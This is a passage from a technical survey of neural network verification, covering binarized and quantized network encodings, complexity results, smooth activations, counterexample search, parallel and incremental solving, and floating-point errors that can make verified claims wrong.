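| ACAS Xu network | Exact rate (ProVe_SLR) | PV, 1 hour | PV, 1 minute | PV, 10 seconds | Upper bound (ε-ProVe) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-3 | 1.43% (8 h 46 min) | 1.12–1.75% | 0.61–2.26% | 0.17–2.92% | 3.61% (65 s) |
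| 4-9 | 0.15% (12 h 21 min) | 0.08–0.29% | 0–1.55% | 0–3.31% | 0.73% (20 s) |
| 5-8 | 2.20% (4 h 35 min) | 1.97–2.57% | 1.55–3.10% | 0.90–4.13% | 4.52% (57 s) |

After one minute, PV's guaranteed intervals were narrower than those CountingProVe had produced for these networks in four hours. PV also ran on an older desktop computer without a GPU. The comparison with ε-ProVe is less one-sided than it looks in the table, since PV found a tighter bound in less time in only 13 of all 36 cases.

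PV can also check statements that combine several probabilities, such as demographic parity, which can require a disadvantaged group's approval rate to be at least 80 percent of the advantaged group's. Boetius and colleagues tested this on networks that predict income from US census data. With networks of ten neurons, PV finished within 30 minutes for up to seven input variables but timed out after an hour with eight. With four variables, it was hardly slower on networks of 10,000 neurons, but these were no more accurate than the small ones and may have had equally simple decision boundaries.

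The number of inputs is the main obstacle because PV splits only on inputs. Splitting on ReLUs, which works better for image classifiers, would produce regions that are not boxes, and computing the probability of such regions is slow.

For larger networks, NNV and n2v offer a statistical method called conformal inference. It runs the network on random inputs and computes a set that contains the output for a new random input with a chosen probability, such as 99 percent. If this set meets the output condition, violations are probably rare but may still exist.

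## Binarized, quantized and smooth networks

Complete verifiers for ReLU networks assume that the network computes with real numbers and that it becomes linear once the state of every ReLU is fixed. The first assumption is often false for networks on phones and embedded devices, which use small integers or single bits to save memory and energy. The second is false for networks with sigmoids, products or attention. An integer network has finitely many inputs, so a complete verifier exists, though it may be slow. For smooth networks, whether a complete verifier exists depends on an old unsolved problem in logic.

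### A binarized neuron as a set of clauses

A binarized network restricts its weights to −1 and 1 and replaces the ReLU with the sign function, so each neuron outputs 1 if its pre-activation is at least zero and −1 otherwise. Take a neuron with three inputs, each −1 or 1:

y = sign(x1 − x2 + x3 + 0.4)

Let the Boolean variable tᵢ be 1 if xᵢ = 1 and 0 if xᵢ = −1, so that xᵢ = 2tᵢ − 1. Substituting this and writing −t2 as ¬t2 − 1 turns the condition for y = 1 into

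t1 + ¬t2 + t3 ≥ 1.3

The left side is a whole number, so rounding the threshold up to 2 doesn't change the neuron's output. The neuron outputs 1 exactly when at least two of the three literals are true. A condition on how many literals in a list are true is called a cardinality constraint. The rounding also removes the real-valued constants of batch normalization, a rescaling step that most binarized networks apply before the sign function.

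If v stands for "y = 1", six clauses express the neuron exactly:

- Two true literals make v true: ¬t1 ∨ t2 ∨ v, ¬t1 ∨ ¬t3 ∨ v, t2 ∨ ¬t3 ∨ v.
- Two false literals make v false: t1 ∨ ¬t2 ∨ ¬v, t1 ∨ t3 ∨ ¬v, ¬t2 ∨ t3 ∨ ¬v.

Listing combinations like this is hopeless for larger neurons. With 100 inputs and a threshold of 50, it would take about 2 × 10²⁹ clauses. Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2017), in *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks*, use a sequential counter instead. It adds a variable r(i, j) that is true if at least j of the first i literals are true:

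r(i, j) ↔ r(i − 1, j) ∨ (lᵢ ∧ r(i − 1, j − 1))

For n literals and a threshold of k, this takes on the order of n·k variables and clauses. *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And its Security Applications* (2019) uses cardinality networks to count violating inputs. These networks sort the literals with a circuit and read the k-th output, which takes fewer variables and clauses.

### SAT solvers for binarized networks

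Narodytska and colleagues produced the first exact encoding of a deep network in Boolean logic. Their digit classifier had 500 hidden neurons and 95.7 percent accuracy, and the average formula had 1.4 million variables and 5 million clauses. They tested whether changing each pixel by at most one grey level could alter the classification, with a limit of five minutes per image. The SAT solver Glucose reached an answer for 180 of 200 images, while an integer-programming solver did so for 130. On digits with photographs as backgrounds, Glucose solved 191 images and proved 138 of them robust. When pixels could change by up to five grey levels, it solved 104 and proved only three robust.

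In *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, Jia and Rinard (2020) removed most of these clauses by building cardinality constraints into the SAT solver. Their solver, MiniSatCS, keeps count of the true and false literals of each neuron. In the example above, if v is false and t1 is true, MiniSatCS immediately infers that t2 is true and t3 is false. MiniSatCS was several orders of magnitude faster on a fully connected digit classifier than solvers that worked on translated constraints.

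They also trained the networks to be easy to verify. The training method set many weights to zero, spread these zeros evenly over the layers, and penalised high thresholds, because a low threshold lets the solver infer a neuron's output from only a few literals. On one large digit classifier, the penalty cut the average solving time from 2,443 seconds to 0.005 seconds, but accuracy on unmodified images fell from 98.9 to 96.3 percent.

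The table compares their binarized networks with the real-valued networks of the same shape that Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues trained for ReLU stability. All have two convolutional and two fully connected layers. Verified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly under every allowed change.

| Images and ε | Seconds per image: binarized | Real-valued | Verified accuracy: binarized | Real-valued |
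|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 0.1 | 0.016 | 5.5 | 89.3% | 94.3% |
| Digits, 0.3 | 0.015 | 7.1 | 66.4% | 80.7% |
| Photographs, 2/255 | 0.027 | 66 | 26.1% | 45.9% |
| Photographs, 8/255 | 0.033 | 61 | 18.9% | 20.3% |

Verifying the binarized networks was 338 to 2,441 times faster. The real-valued times come from the earlier paper, so the hardware differed, but that cannot explain such a large gap. The binarized version has lower verified accuracy in every row, by almost 20 percentage points in the third, so Jia and Rinard are generous to call it comparable in most cases, at least for these networks. On a larger architecture, the binarized networks did better at the larger values of ε, partly because the real-valued verifier timed out on up to 24 percent of the images.

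*An SMT-Based Approach for Verifying Binarized Neural Networks* (Amir, Wu and colleagues, 2020) extended Marabou to networks in which only some layers are binarized. Integer programming has also remained in use. *On Integer Programming for the Binarized Neural Network Verification Problem* (2025) describes how Han and Gómez tightened the integer programming encoding in 2021 by studying the convex hull of a single neuron, much as Anderson and colleagues had done for ReLUs.

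Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025) report the strongest recent results in *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks*. Their solver also treats cardinality constraints directly, but it produces a proof of every unsat answer, which a separate, formally verified program checks. They tested it on 125 true robustness properties, each stating that flipping a limited number of input bits never changes the output. With a 500-second limit, the solver proved all 125 and the checker confirmed 124. A leading SAT solver working on ordinary clauses managed 77. The comparison included only solvers that produce proofs, so it left out MiniSatCS.

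### Integer networks and bit-vectors

Few networks in practical use are binarized. Quantization to between 4 and 8 bits is much more common. *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić, 2020) describes a neuron in a quantized network as adding up its weighted inputs exactly, dividing the sum by a power of two, rounding down, and clipping the result to a range that starts at 0. The graph of this function is a staircase whose number of steps grows exponentially with the number of bits, whereas a ReLU has two linear pieces. Splitting on pieces and solving linear programs is therefore extremely inefficient for quantized networks.

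Verifiers for these networks therefore represent numbers as bit-vectors, which are fixed-length strings of bits. The SMT solver translates additions and multiplications into the logic circuits that a processor would use and passes the result to a SAT solver. Dividing by a power of two and rounding down drops the lowest bits, so the encoding reproduces the network's arithmetic exactly.

A property proved for the real-valued network can fail after quantization, so the quantized network has to be verified directly. Suppose the output weights of the small network f are 0.65 instead of 1. Its maximum is then 1.3, and a verifier can prove that it stays below 1.4. If the integer version stores weights as multiples of 1/4, each 0.65 becomes 0.75, and the output at (1, 0) is 1.5. Rounding the activations adds more error. If a layer rounds down to whole numbers, two neurons that should each output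 0.9 contribute 0 to the next layer instead of 1.8. Quantization can also make a false property true. Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner built a network that meets or violates its specification depending on the number of bits, and they found the same effect in practical networks.

### Where the PSPACE-hardness comes from

Henzinger and colleagues proved that verifying quantized networks is PSPACE-hard when the specification is a bit-vector formula. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It contains NP, and most theorists believe it is larger.

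The proof translates Boolean formulas with "for all" and "there exists" into networks. For example, in the true statement "for every a there is a b that differs from a", b can be written as a two-bit table with one entry for each value of a. The network outputs the constant 01 for a, which lists both of its values, and passes on a two-bit input as the table for b. The specification requires that a and b differ in every position, and the input 10 meets it. With k "for all" variables, the table has 2ᵏ entries and the network needs numbers 2ᵏ bits wide. The problem statement stays short because writing down the number 2ᵏ takes only about k digits.

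Henzinger and colleagues suggested that this result helps explain why verifiers for quantized networks lagged so far behind the others. Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026), in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, show that this reading is misleading. If the weights are already quantized, the problem's input contains full-width numbers, so a counterexample is never much longer than the network's description and can serve as an NP certificate. The extra hardness appears only if the problem gives exact rational weights and a bit-width to round them to, and the specification is a bit-vector formula.

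| Network | Linear specification | Bit-vector specification |
|---|---|---|
| Weights already quantized | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Rational weights, run in a given fixed-point format | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Rational weights, run in a floating-point format with exponents of fixed width | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Rational weights, run in any floating-point format | NP-complete | PSPACE-hard, in NEXPTIME |

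NEXPTIME is the counterpart of NP with certificates of exponential length. To show that the fixed-point problem is in PSPACE, Alsmann and colleagues read all numbers one bit at a time, starting from the lowest bit, which requires storing the carries but never a whole number. Floating-point addition first shifts one number to align it with the other. If exponents can be arbitrarily wide, the shift can be too long to store, and the exact complexity is open.

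A 6-bit or 8-bit network with a robustness property belongs in the top row, so the theory gives no reason to expect it to be harder in the worst case than a ReLU network. Henzinger and colleagues' experiments also suggest that the difficulty comes from the encoding. They tested both encodings on a 6-bit digit classifier with 96 hidden neurons, measuring ε in integer steps. With ε = 2, the older bit-vector encoding settled 20 percent of the images and theirs settled 95 percent. With ε = 4, the figures were 1 and 56 percent.

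Most of this gain came from using interval arithmetic to find neurons that can never reach the lower or upper clipping limit, and leaving those cases out of the encoding. This also works for ReLU networks. Without this step, the number of settled images fell from 318 to 88. Two other simplifications, using the fewest possible bits for each sum and reusing multiplications, added only two or three images each.

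### Why splitting never makes a smooth network linear

The sigmoid σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) and tanh are curved almost everywhere, so they stay curved on every piece when a verifier splits the range of z. No finite set of splits therefore makes the network linear, as fixing an activation pattern does for a ReLU network, and no leaf of the search tree reduces to an exact linear program.

Products of two varying quantities cause the same problem. If x and y both lie in [0, 1], the tightest convex relaxation of xy allows every value from 0 to 1/2 at the point (1/2, 1/2), where the product is 1/4. Halving both ranges reduces the gap between the upper and lower bounds at the centre of each new box from 1/2 to 1/8, and further splits shrink it but never eliminate it.

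Attention, the central operation of transformers, combines these difficulties. It computes a score for each pair of positions as a sum of products in which both factors depend on the input. Softmax then turns the scores s₁, …, sₙ into weights e^sᵢ/(e^s₁ + … + e^sₙ), and the layer multiplies these weights by values that also depend on the input.

### The limit set by the exponential function

Alfred Tarski showed that statements about real numbers are decidable if they use only addition, multiplication, comparison and logical operators, including "for all" and "there exists". He then asked whether this remains true if they may also use the exponential function. This question, known as Tarski's exponential function problem, had been open since the 1950s. In 2023, *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues) connected it to neural network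 verification.

They consider networks that may use ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and NLReLU, defined as ln(ReLU(z) + 1). They prove that verifying such networks exactly is decidable if and only if Tarski's problem has a positive answer. One direction is straightforward, because the exponential function can define all four activations. For example, h = σ(z) is equivalent to h(e^z + 1) = e^z.

The other direction requires expressing products and exponentials with linear constraints and activation functions. This is plausible with a logarithm, since requiring ln a + ln b = ln c forces c = ab, and requiring ln c = b forces c = e^b. Verification only involves checking whether an input exists, while Tarski's statements can also contain "for all". Isac and colleagues can ignore this difference because, by a known theorem, every statement in this theory is equivalent to one that uses only "there exists".

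The equivalence as stated covers the four activations as a set, so it does not rule out an easier method for networks that contain only sigmoids, although an algorithm for Tarski's problem would verify those too. Isac and colleagues knew of no algorithm guaranteed to terminate with a correct answer on smooth networks.

### Completeness up to a tolerance

A verifier can still give a weaker guarantee, completeness up to a tolerance ε. For the property that f stays below t, this means that the verifier always terminates, answers "unsat" only if the property holds, and answers "sat" only with an input where f is at least t − ε. Here ε is an error in the output, not the size of a perturbation. An unsat answer still proves the property, but a sat answer may come with an input that doesn't violate it. If the maximum of f lies between t − ε and t, both answers are allowed.

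Branch-and-bound on the input region achieves this if its bounds tighten as the boxes shrink. Once the upper bound on a box is within ε of the output at some point in it, the verifier can discard the box if the bound is below t. Otherwise, it can return that point as an acceptable sat answer. For the small network f and t = 2, a verifier could return (1, 0.001), where f is 2, or a point where f is slightly less than 2.

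Isac and colleagues define the tolerant question as whether the output can reach −ε instead of 0. They cite a proof that this question is NP-complete for Lipschitz-continuous activations, which have a bounded slope, such as sigmoid, tanh and ReLU. They also prove that any property made of linear conditions joined by "and", "or" and "not" reduces to whether one output can reach zero. With a tolerance, verifying smooth networks is therefore in the same complexity class as verifying ReLU networks.

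### Choosing where to split a curve

A sigmoid has no obvious split point, unlike a ReLU, which is linear on each side of zero. If the input z ranges from −2 to 10, splitting at the midpoint, 4, accomplishes little because the function rises from 0.12 to 0.98 on the left part and by less than 0.02 on the right, which leaves almost all of the curvature in one piece. Splitting at zero is better here but would be useless if z ranged from 1 to 10.

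*Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) presents GenBaB, a method that optimises split points before verification starts and stores them in a lookup table. During the search, the verifier only has to look up a point for the current range. To choose which neuron to split, GenBaB estimates how much each candidate would improve the output bound, reusing linear bounds to make the estimates fast. The same procedure works on any computation built from nonlinear functions. Shi and colleagues also apply it to optimal power flow, the problem of running an electricity grid at the lowest cost within its physical limits.

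GenBaB is part of α,β-CROWN, which used it when winning the 2023, 2024 and 2026 competitions. These wins do not measure GenBaB's contribution alone, because the overall score also depends on α,β-CROWN's methods for ReLU networks.

### Refining a sigmoid from false alarms

Marabou instead uses incremental linearization, which Wu and colleagues added for sigmoid and tanh. Like NeVer, it first solves an approximate problem, then refines the approximation after each false alarm. It compares the solution with the real curve and, where the two disagree, adds linear constraints that exclude the solution.

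Suppose that the solution contains a sigmoid with z = 1 and h = 0.9. The true value is σ(1) = 0.731, so the point lies above the curve. For z ≥ 0 the sigmoid bends downwards and stays below each of its tangents, which gives the valid constraint

h ≤ 0.731 + 0.197(z − 1)

It excludes the false point and many others near it. A point below the curve, such as h = 0.6, needs a chord instead. The chord from z = 0 to z = 1 is a valid lower bound only between its ends, so this refinement also splits the range of z.

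Each step focuses on the part of the curve that caused the false alarm, whereas a point taken from a lookup table depends only on the range. But the loop can keep running with ever smaller errors, so it needs a tolerance to guarantee an answer. Marabou has only a fixed relaxation for nonlinear functions other than sigmoid and tanh.

### Vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and applies attention to them. With 16 patches, each attention head computes 256 scores. If the vectors it compares have 16 entries, this takes 4,096 products before softmax. The verifier has to relax every product, exponential and division, and errors in the scores carry over into the attention weights and then into the next layer.

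It also has to track how these quantities depend on one another. Suppose two scores, s₁ and s₂, each lie between −1 and 1. Softmax then gives the first a weight of σ(s₁ − s₂), which lies between 0.12 and 0.88. Bounding softmax's numerator and denominator separately gives a range from 0.07 to 3.7, although no weight can exceed 1. Tight relaxations of whole operations therefore matter more here than in ReLU networks, where each relaxation involves a single neuron.

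The 2026 competition included vit_2023, a set of vision-transformer instances. Ladner and colleagues list at least two tools that attempted it: α,β-CROWN, whose bound propagation supports transformers, and ACT, from the University of New South Wales.

### Networks inside a control loop

When a network controls a machine, its output changes the state that it receives next. The equations of motion are often nonlinear even if the controller uses only ReLUs. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, verify such systems over a fixed number of time steps, each of the form

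xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + (F(xₜ) + B·u(xₜ) + e)·δ

Here u is the network, F describes the motion without control, B translates the network's output into changes of the state, e is a disturbance and δ is the step length. The property is that every trajectory reaches a goal region and avoids unsafe states along the way.

Earlier tools either encoded the whole system as a MILP, which limited the size of the network, or analysed the controller and the motion separately, which lost the connection between them. CLIPPER, an algorithm by Akinwande and colleagues, chains the time steps into one large computation and propagates bounds through all of it on a GPU. For each component of F, it starts with a lower and an upper value at each point of a grid. Joining neighbouring points gives two surfaces made of flat pieces, with that component between them. CLIPPER then encloses both surfaces between two linear functions,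 whose slopes it can optimise as α,β-CROWN optimises α.

If the bounds are too loose, CLIPPER can split either the pre-activation range of a neuron in the controller or the range of one state variable at one time step. Splitting a state variable's range tightens the enclosure of every function that uses the variable. Akinwande and colleagues report significant improvements over earlier tools.

Splitting brings the linear bounds closer to the grid's surfaces, but it does not bring those surfaces closer to F. Even at the finest level of splitting, an apparent violation may come from the gap between the surfaces and F, and removing it would require a finer grid.

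## Early counterexample search, parallel solving and reuse between queries

Branch-and-bound is usually the slowest part of a complete verifier, so most tools first try two faster methods that do not affect soundness. They start with an attack, which looks for a counterexample by optimisation or sampling. If the attack fails, they compute a bound for the whole input region, and they start splitting only if that bound does not prove the property.

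### Gradient attacks

The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which searches for an input with a high violation margin, a measure of how close the input comes to violating the property. For "f stays below t", the margin is f(x) − t, and any input in the region with a margin of at least zero is a counterexample. For a classifier that should output class c, the margin is the largest difference f_j − f_c over all rival classes j. PGD starts at a random input and computes the gradient of the margin. It then moves each coordinate a fixed step in the direction that raises the margin, and moves any coordinate that has left the region back to the nearest limit. It repeats this update until it finds a counterexample or reaches its step limit.

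The property that the small network f stays below 1.5 is false, and PGD can find a counterexample starting from (0.2, 0.1). Both ReLUs are active there and f = 2·x1, so PGD changes only x1. With steps of 0.25, it moves through (0.45, 0.1) and (0.7, 0.1) to (0.95, 0.1), where f = 1.9. From (−0.5, 0.1) it never moves, because both ReLUs are inactive there and f is flat. PGD therefore uses many random starts. The flat part covers a quarter of the square, so the chance that ten starts all land in it is about one in a million.

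Researchers designed most attacks for local robustness. In 2021 Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer introduced DNNF, a tool that applies them to other properties. According to *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025), DNNF turns a property into an equivalent set of local robustness properties, on which it can run PGD and several other attacks. For example, adding a second output that always equals 1.5 to the small network gives a two-class classifier, and f stays below 1.5 within distance 1 of (0, 0) exactly if this classifier predicts the constant class everywhere in that region. If a violation requires two conditions with margins a and b, extra layers can compute the smaller margin as a − ReLU(a − b). *DNNV* (2021) uses such reductions for verifiers too, because some of them accept only local robustness properties.

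An attack can also work without gradients. *Fast Falsification of Neural Networks using Property Directed Testing* (2021) describes a sampling-based search that works with any activation function. On one ACAS Xu network that violates property 2, it found a counterexample after 36 samples and 0.01 seconds. On another it needed 69,740 samples and 19 seconds, and failed in 4 of 100 runs. Reluplex had taken 39 minutes on average to refute this property. Exact counting found violation rates of 0.15 to 2.2 percent on three of these networks, which makes the speed less surprising. At those rates, even uniform random sampling would need only about 45 to 670 samples on average.

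A verifier can keep looking for counterexamples after it starts splitting. Oliva does this through its search order, and Zhang and colleagues report speed-ups of up to 25 times on digit classifiers and 80 times on photograph classifiers. According to Ladner and colleagues, the search in the verifier ACT draws partly on eager falsification, which prioritizes refuting a property over proving it.

### What an attack and a quick bound can decide

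Many instances can be decided without a search tree. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entry in the 2026 competition, runs PGD, then CROWN, then CROWN with optimised slopes, and returns "unknown" if all three fail. It decided 1,551 of the 3,373 instances in the main track (46 percent) on a machine without a GPU, while the winner, α,β-CROWN, decided 94 percent. The table compares the two on some of the benchmarks, using Ladner and colleagues' results.

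| Benchmark | Counterexamples: SuperSimple | α,β-CROWN | Proofs: SuperSimple | α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 662 | 662 | 161 | 418 |
| Malware classifiers | 29 | 29 | 120 | 121 |
| ACAS Xu networks | 38 | 47 | 54 | 139 |
| Photographs, 100 classes | 33 | 33 | 0 | 127 |
| Photographs, 200 classes | 35 | 38 | 0 | 139 |
| Hidden counterexamples | 0 | 45 | 11 | 14 |
| All 24 benchmarks | 1,007 | 1,182 | 544 | 1,982 |

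The winner found 175 more counterexamples, but all but 19 of these come from special cases. One benchmark, designed to hide counterexamples from PGD, accounts for 45, and another 16 belong to networks that encode 3SAT formulas. The other 95 belong to six benchmarks on which SuperSimple has no results. On four of those six, SobolBox, a tool that only samples and optimises, found 43 of the winner's 47 counterexamples, so they were not hard to find. A fifth benchmark, which accounts for 36 of the 95, consists of binarized traffic-sign classifiers. These networks use the sign function, which is flat on both sides of zero, so a plain gradient attack has no direction to follow.

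For ordinary ReLU networks, a gradient attack finds nearly all the counterexamples that any tool finds. Some instances that no tool decided may also have counterexamples. Two thirds of SuperSimple's counterexamples came from one benchmark, the sentence classifiers. The organisers penalised 14 further SuperSimple answers, all on the 3SAT networks.

Exact search matters much more for proofs. The winner proved 1,438 more properties than SuperSimple, partly because of how the designers chose the instances. For both photograph benchmarks, they had removed every image that CROWN alone could prove robust, so SuperSimple's zeros there don't show how it would do on typical images. On the malware classifiers, SuperSimple proved all but one of the properties that the winner proved, so that benchmark can no longer distinguish good verifiers from simple ones.

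### Dividing a query among processors

When the attack and the first bound both fail, the verifier can still shorten the search by working on several branches at once. GPU verifiers bound subproblems in batches. For CPUs, *Parallelization Techniques for Verifying Neural Networks* (Wu, Ozdemir et al., 2020) describes split-and-conquer, an algorithm implemented in Marabou. It divides the query into as many parts as there are processors and gives each part a time budget. If a part exceeds its budget, the algorithm divides it again, gives the new parts larger budgets, and queues them until processors are free.

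With eight processors and an ACAS Xu network, the solver starts by dividing the query into eight parts, each with a 30-second time limit. It divides any part that times out into four more, each with a 45-second limit, and so on. This repeated division keeps the processors busy when some parts are much harder than others.

A call that times out contributes nothing to the proof. Since each of these calls leads to four new ones, fewer than a quarter of all calls can time out. The share of time wasted can be larger, though, because a call that times out always runs for its full time limit.

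Splitting a query unevenly limits the gain from solving its parts in parallel. In an example from Wu and colleagues, one split gives parts that take 10 and 300 seconds, and another gives parts that take 150 and 160. Both require 310 seconds of work, but with two processors the first split takes 300 seconds and the second takes 160.

The algorithm looks for even splits by computing the polarity of each unstable neuron, which is (l + u)/(u − l) for pre-activation bounds l and u. If the bounds are −1 and 9, the polarity is 0.8, and the inactive case is probably much easier than the active one. The algorithm therefore splits on a neuron with polarity close to zero, chosen from the 5 percent of unstable neurons nearest the input. Polarity also helps find counterexamples, because the search can try the state with the wider range first.

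Before splitting, the algorithm can also remove neurons that would be poor choices to split on. It fixes each unstable neuron in its easier state and runs the solver for two seconds. If the solver proves that no counterexample exists in that state, the neuron must be in the other state in any counterexample. In the query asking whether the small network f can reach 2.5, this step shows that both neurons must be active, so no neurons remain to split.

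Wu and colleagues tested several versions with a one-hour limit per query. The table shows how many queries each settled.

| Queries | One core | Eight cores, input splits | Eight cores, ReLU splits | Eight cores, all techniques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu networks (180) | 141 | 175 | 170 | 176 |
| Aircraft taxiing, from camera images (200) | 175 | 144 | 181 | 184 |
| Digits (300) | 151 | 97 | 203 | 214 |
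| Total (680) | 467 | 416 | 554 | 574 |

The choice of splits mattered more than the number of cores. Eight cores with input splits settled fewer queries than one core without them, because input splits do little to simplify queries on images and the cores mostly repeated the same work.

Using many more processors can help when the splits suit the network. Wu and colleagues ran five of the hardest ACAS Xu proofs, on networks with only five inputs, using between 4 and 1,000 cloud workers. The running time fell steadily until there were more than a hundred workers, and levelled off only once it was down to a few minutes.

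### Portfolios

Marabou 2.0 also has what Wu and colleagues call a portfolio mode, which runs the whole query on every processor with a different random seed and stops as soon as one run finishes. This mode uses the randomness in DeepSoI, which can lead one run to a counterexample long before another. Suppose a run takes either 10 or 1,000 seconds, with equal probability. A single run takes 505 seconds on average, while the first of four independent runs finishes after 72 seconds on average, so four processors give a speed-up of about seven.

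A portfolio gains nothing if all runs take about the same time. This is more likely for true properties, where every run has to complete a proof. Combining different algorithms may then work better than combining different seeds. In the 2020 experiments, a hypothetical portfolio of Marabou's versions and the verifier Neurify solved significantly more queries than a portfolio of Marabou's versions alone.

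### Reusing a search tree after the weights change

Developers often change a network after verifying it, for example by rounding its weights or retraining it on inputs it got wrong. The old proof does not apply to the new network, but the splits that worked before will probably work again. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) presents IVAN, which saves the search tree and starts the next verification from its leaves. The leaves cover the whole problem, so proving the property at every leaf proves it for the new network. If the bound at a leaf does not prove the property, IVAN splits that leaf further. The new network must have the same architecture, because the saved splits are on individual ReLUs.

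The earlier proof that f stays below 2.5 required computing five bounds and had three leaves, each with an upper bound of 2. If all first-layer weights grow by 5 percent, the leaf bounds rise to 2.1, and IVAN can prove the property again by computing only three bounds, one per leaf.

IVAN also measures how much each split improved the bound in its worse half. If the improvement was too small, IVAN removes the split and keeps only one of the two subtrees below it. It adds the measured improvements to the score it uses to choose new splits. In Ugare and colleagues' example, a verifier that starts from scratch computes nine bounds. Reusing the tree reduces this to five, and pruning the tree before reusing it reduces it to three.

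IVAN was tested on image classifiers whose weights had been rounded to 16-bit or 8-bit integers. The table shows its speed-ups over a verifier that starts from scratch.

| Network | 16 bits: tree reuse only | 16 bits: full IVAN | 8 bits: tree reuse only | 8 bits: full IVAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 2.5 | 4.4 | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| Digits, convolutional | 1.6 | 3.1 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
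| Photographs, convolutional | 1.0 | 2.5 | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| Photographs, wide | 1.4 | 1.9 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| Photographs, deep | 1.6 | 3.2 | 1.2 | 1.3 |

IVAN's gain shrinks as the change to the network grows, and on the wide network with 8-bit weights, reusing the old tree alone slowed the verifier down. IVAN helps most on hard queries. In the best case, it cut the time from 76 to 1.7 seconds by pruning a tree of 345 nodes to 28. On the ACAS Xu networks, where it reused input splits, it was 9.5 times faster than the baseline with 16-bit weights and 3.1 times faster with 8-bit weights. The baseline for the image classifiers solved a linear program at every node. A GPU verifier, which bounds many nodes at once, might gain less from a smaller tree.

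Ugare and colleagues also prove a limit on how much the last layer's weights can change, with all other weights fixed, while the old tree still proves the property. The limit is the smallest margin at any leaf, divided by the product of two lengths: the largest possible length of the vector that enters the last layer, and the length of the vector that defines the output condition. If the property barely holds, the limit is therefore close to zero. For the small network, the leaf margins are 0.5, the vector (h1, h2) has length at most 2, and the output condition's vector has length 1, so the limit is 0.25. Changing the output weights from (1, 1) to (1.25, 1) raises the maximum of f from 2 to exactly 2.5, so the limit is exact in this case.

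### Reusing conflicts and bounds on the same network

If the network's weights stay the same between queries, a verifier can reuse conclusions as well as splits. For example, Elsaleh and colleagues' version of Marabou keeps its conflicts, which are the combinations of ReLU states that its learned clauses forbid. The same method works with any branch-and-bound verifier.

A conflict remains valid only if every counterexample to the new query is also a counterexample to the old one. In the small network, f can reach 2.5 only if the first ReLU is active. This also holds for a smaller box or a threshold of 2.7. It fails for a threshold of 1.5, because f(1, −1) = 2 with the first pre-activation at zero, and f stays above 1.5 at nearby points where the first ReLU is inactive.

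The same condition applies to a search for the largest ε at which a classifier is robust. When the search moves to a smaller ε, the solver can reuse all its conflicts and its bounds on hidden neurons, though recomputing the bounds would make them tighter. When the search moves to a larger ε, the solver can reuse neither.

### Stopping early and choosing settings

Some queries will time out whatever the verifier reuses, and each one takes the full time limit. To build a benchmark for the 2026 competition, Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness properties of six image classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per property. Ladner and colleagues report that 2,994 runs timed out, using about 830 hours of computation without producing an answer.

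In 2025 Kaulen, König and Hoos proposed predicting during the search whether branch-and-bound will finish in time, and stopping runs that probably won't. On Kaulen's 60,000 properties, a perfect predictor that took 100 seconds to stop each run that would time out would save about 750 of the 830 hours. A wrong prediction can make the verifier return "unknown" for a property it would have solved, but it cannot produce a false proof or counterexample.

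Running time also depends on a verifier's settings. IVAN, for example, has a threshold that determines which splits count as ineffective, and reordering the splits gave no speed-up when it was set to zero. Wu and colleagues chose the settings for split-and-conquer by trying combinations on a small set of queries. In 2026 Kaulen and Hoos published a method that automates this choice for α,β-CROWN. Competition teams set their tools' parameters themselves, so the rankings partly reflect how well each team tuned its tool. NeuralSAT finished fourth in 2026, although its developers say it needs no tuning.

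## Numerical errors, wrong answers and checkable proofs

Proofs that a verification algorithm is sound and complete assume exact arithmetic and a bug-free implementation. In practice, verifiers have bugs, and both they and the networks they check round their results. An "unsat" answer can therefore be wrong even when the algorithm is correct.

### How rounding breaks a true property

Most networks run in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, which keeps about seven decimal digits and rounds the result of every operation, so the order of the operations can change the result. For example, at the input x1 = 1 and x2 = 5/2²⁶ (about 0.00000007), the exact output of the small network f is 2, so the property "f is at most 2" holds. In 32-bit arithmetic, the two neurons output 1 + 2⁻²³ and 1 − 2⁻²⁴. A program that adds them and then subtracts 2 gets 0, because the sum rounds to 2. A program that subtracts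 2 from the first output and then adds the second gets 2⁻²⁴, which is greater than 0, so the property is false for this program.

An error of this size cannot change the answer to whether f stays below 2.5, because the margin is 0.5. Rounding can change the answer only when the margin is smaller than the accumulated error, which tends to grow with network size.

Monotonicity is especially vulnerable to rounding errors, because it compares outputs at inputs that may be arbitrarily close together. The activation function SoftSign, x/(|x| + 1), never decreases in exact arithmetic. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, show that its 32-bit floating-point version can decrease. It returns 0.9375 at 15 but 0.93749994 at 15.000003.

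### Attacks on verified networks

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, turned such errors into an attack. Their target was MIPVerify, the MILP verifier of Tjeng and colleagues, applied to robustly trained classifiers of digits and photographs. The attack has three steps:

1. Darken an image until the verifier only just claims that the network is robust around it. Reducing the brightness factor by another 10⁻⁷ or less would make the verifier withdraw the claim.
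2. Use the verifier to find the allowed image with the smallest margin.
3. Change patches of that image at random, by at most 2 × 10⁻⁷ per pixel, until the deployed network misclassifies it.

The first step works because the smallest margin around an image changes continuously with the image. Somewhere between a robust image and a non-robust one, this margin is therefore positive but as small as the attacker likes.

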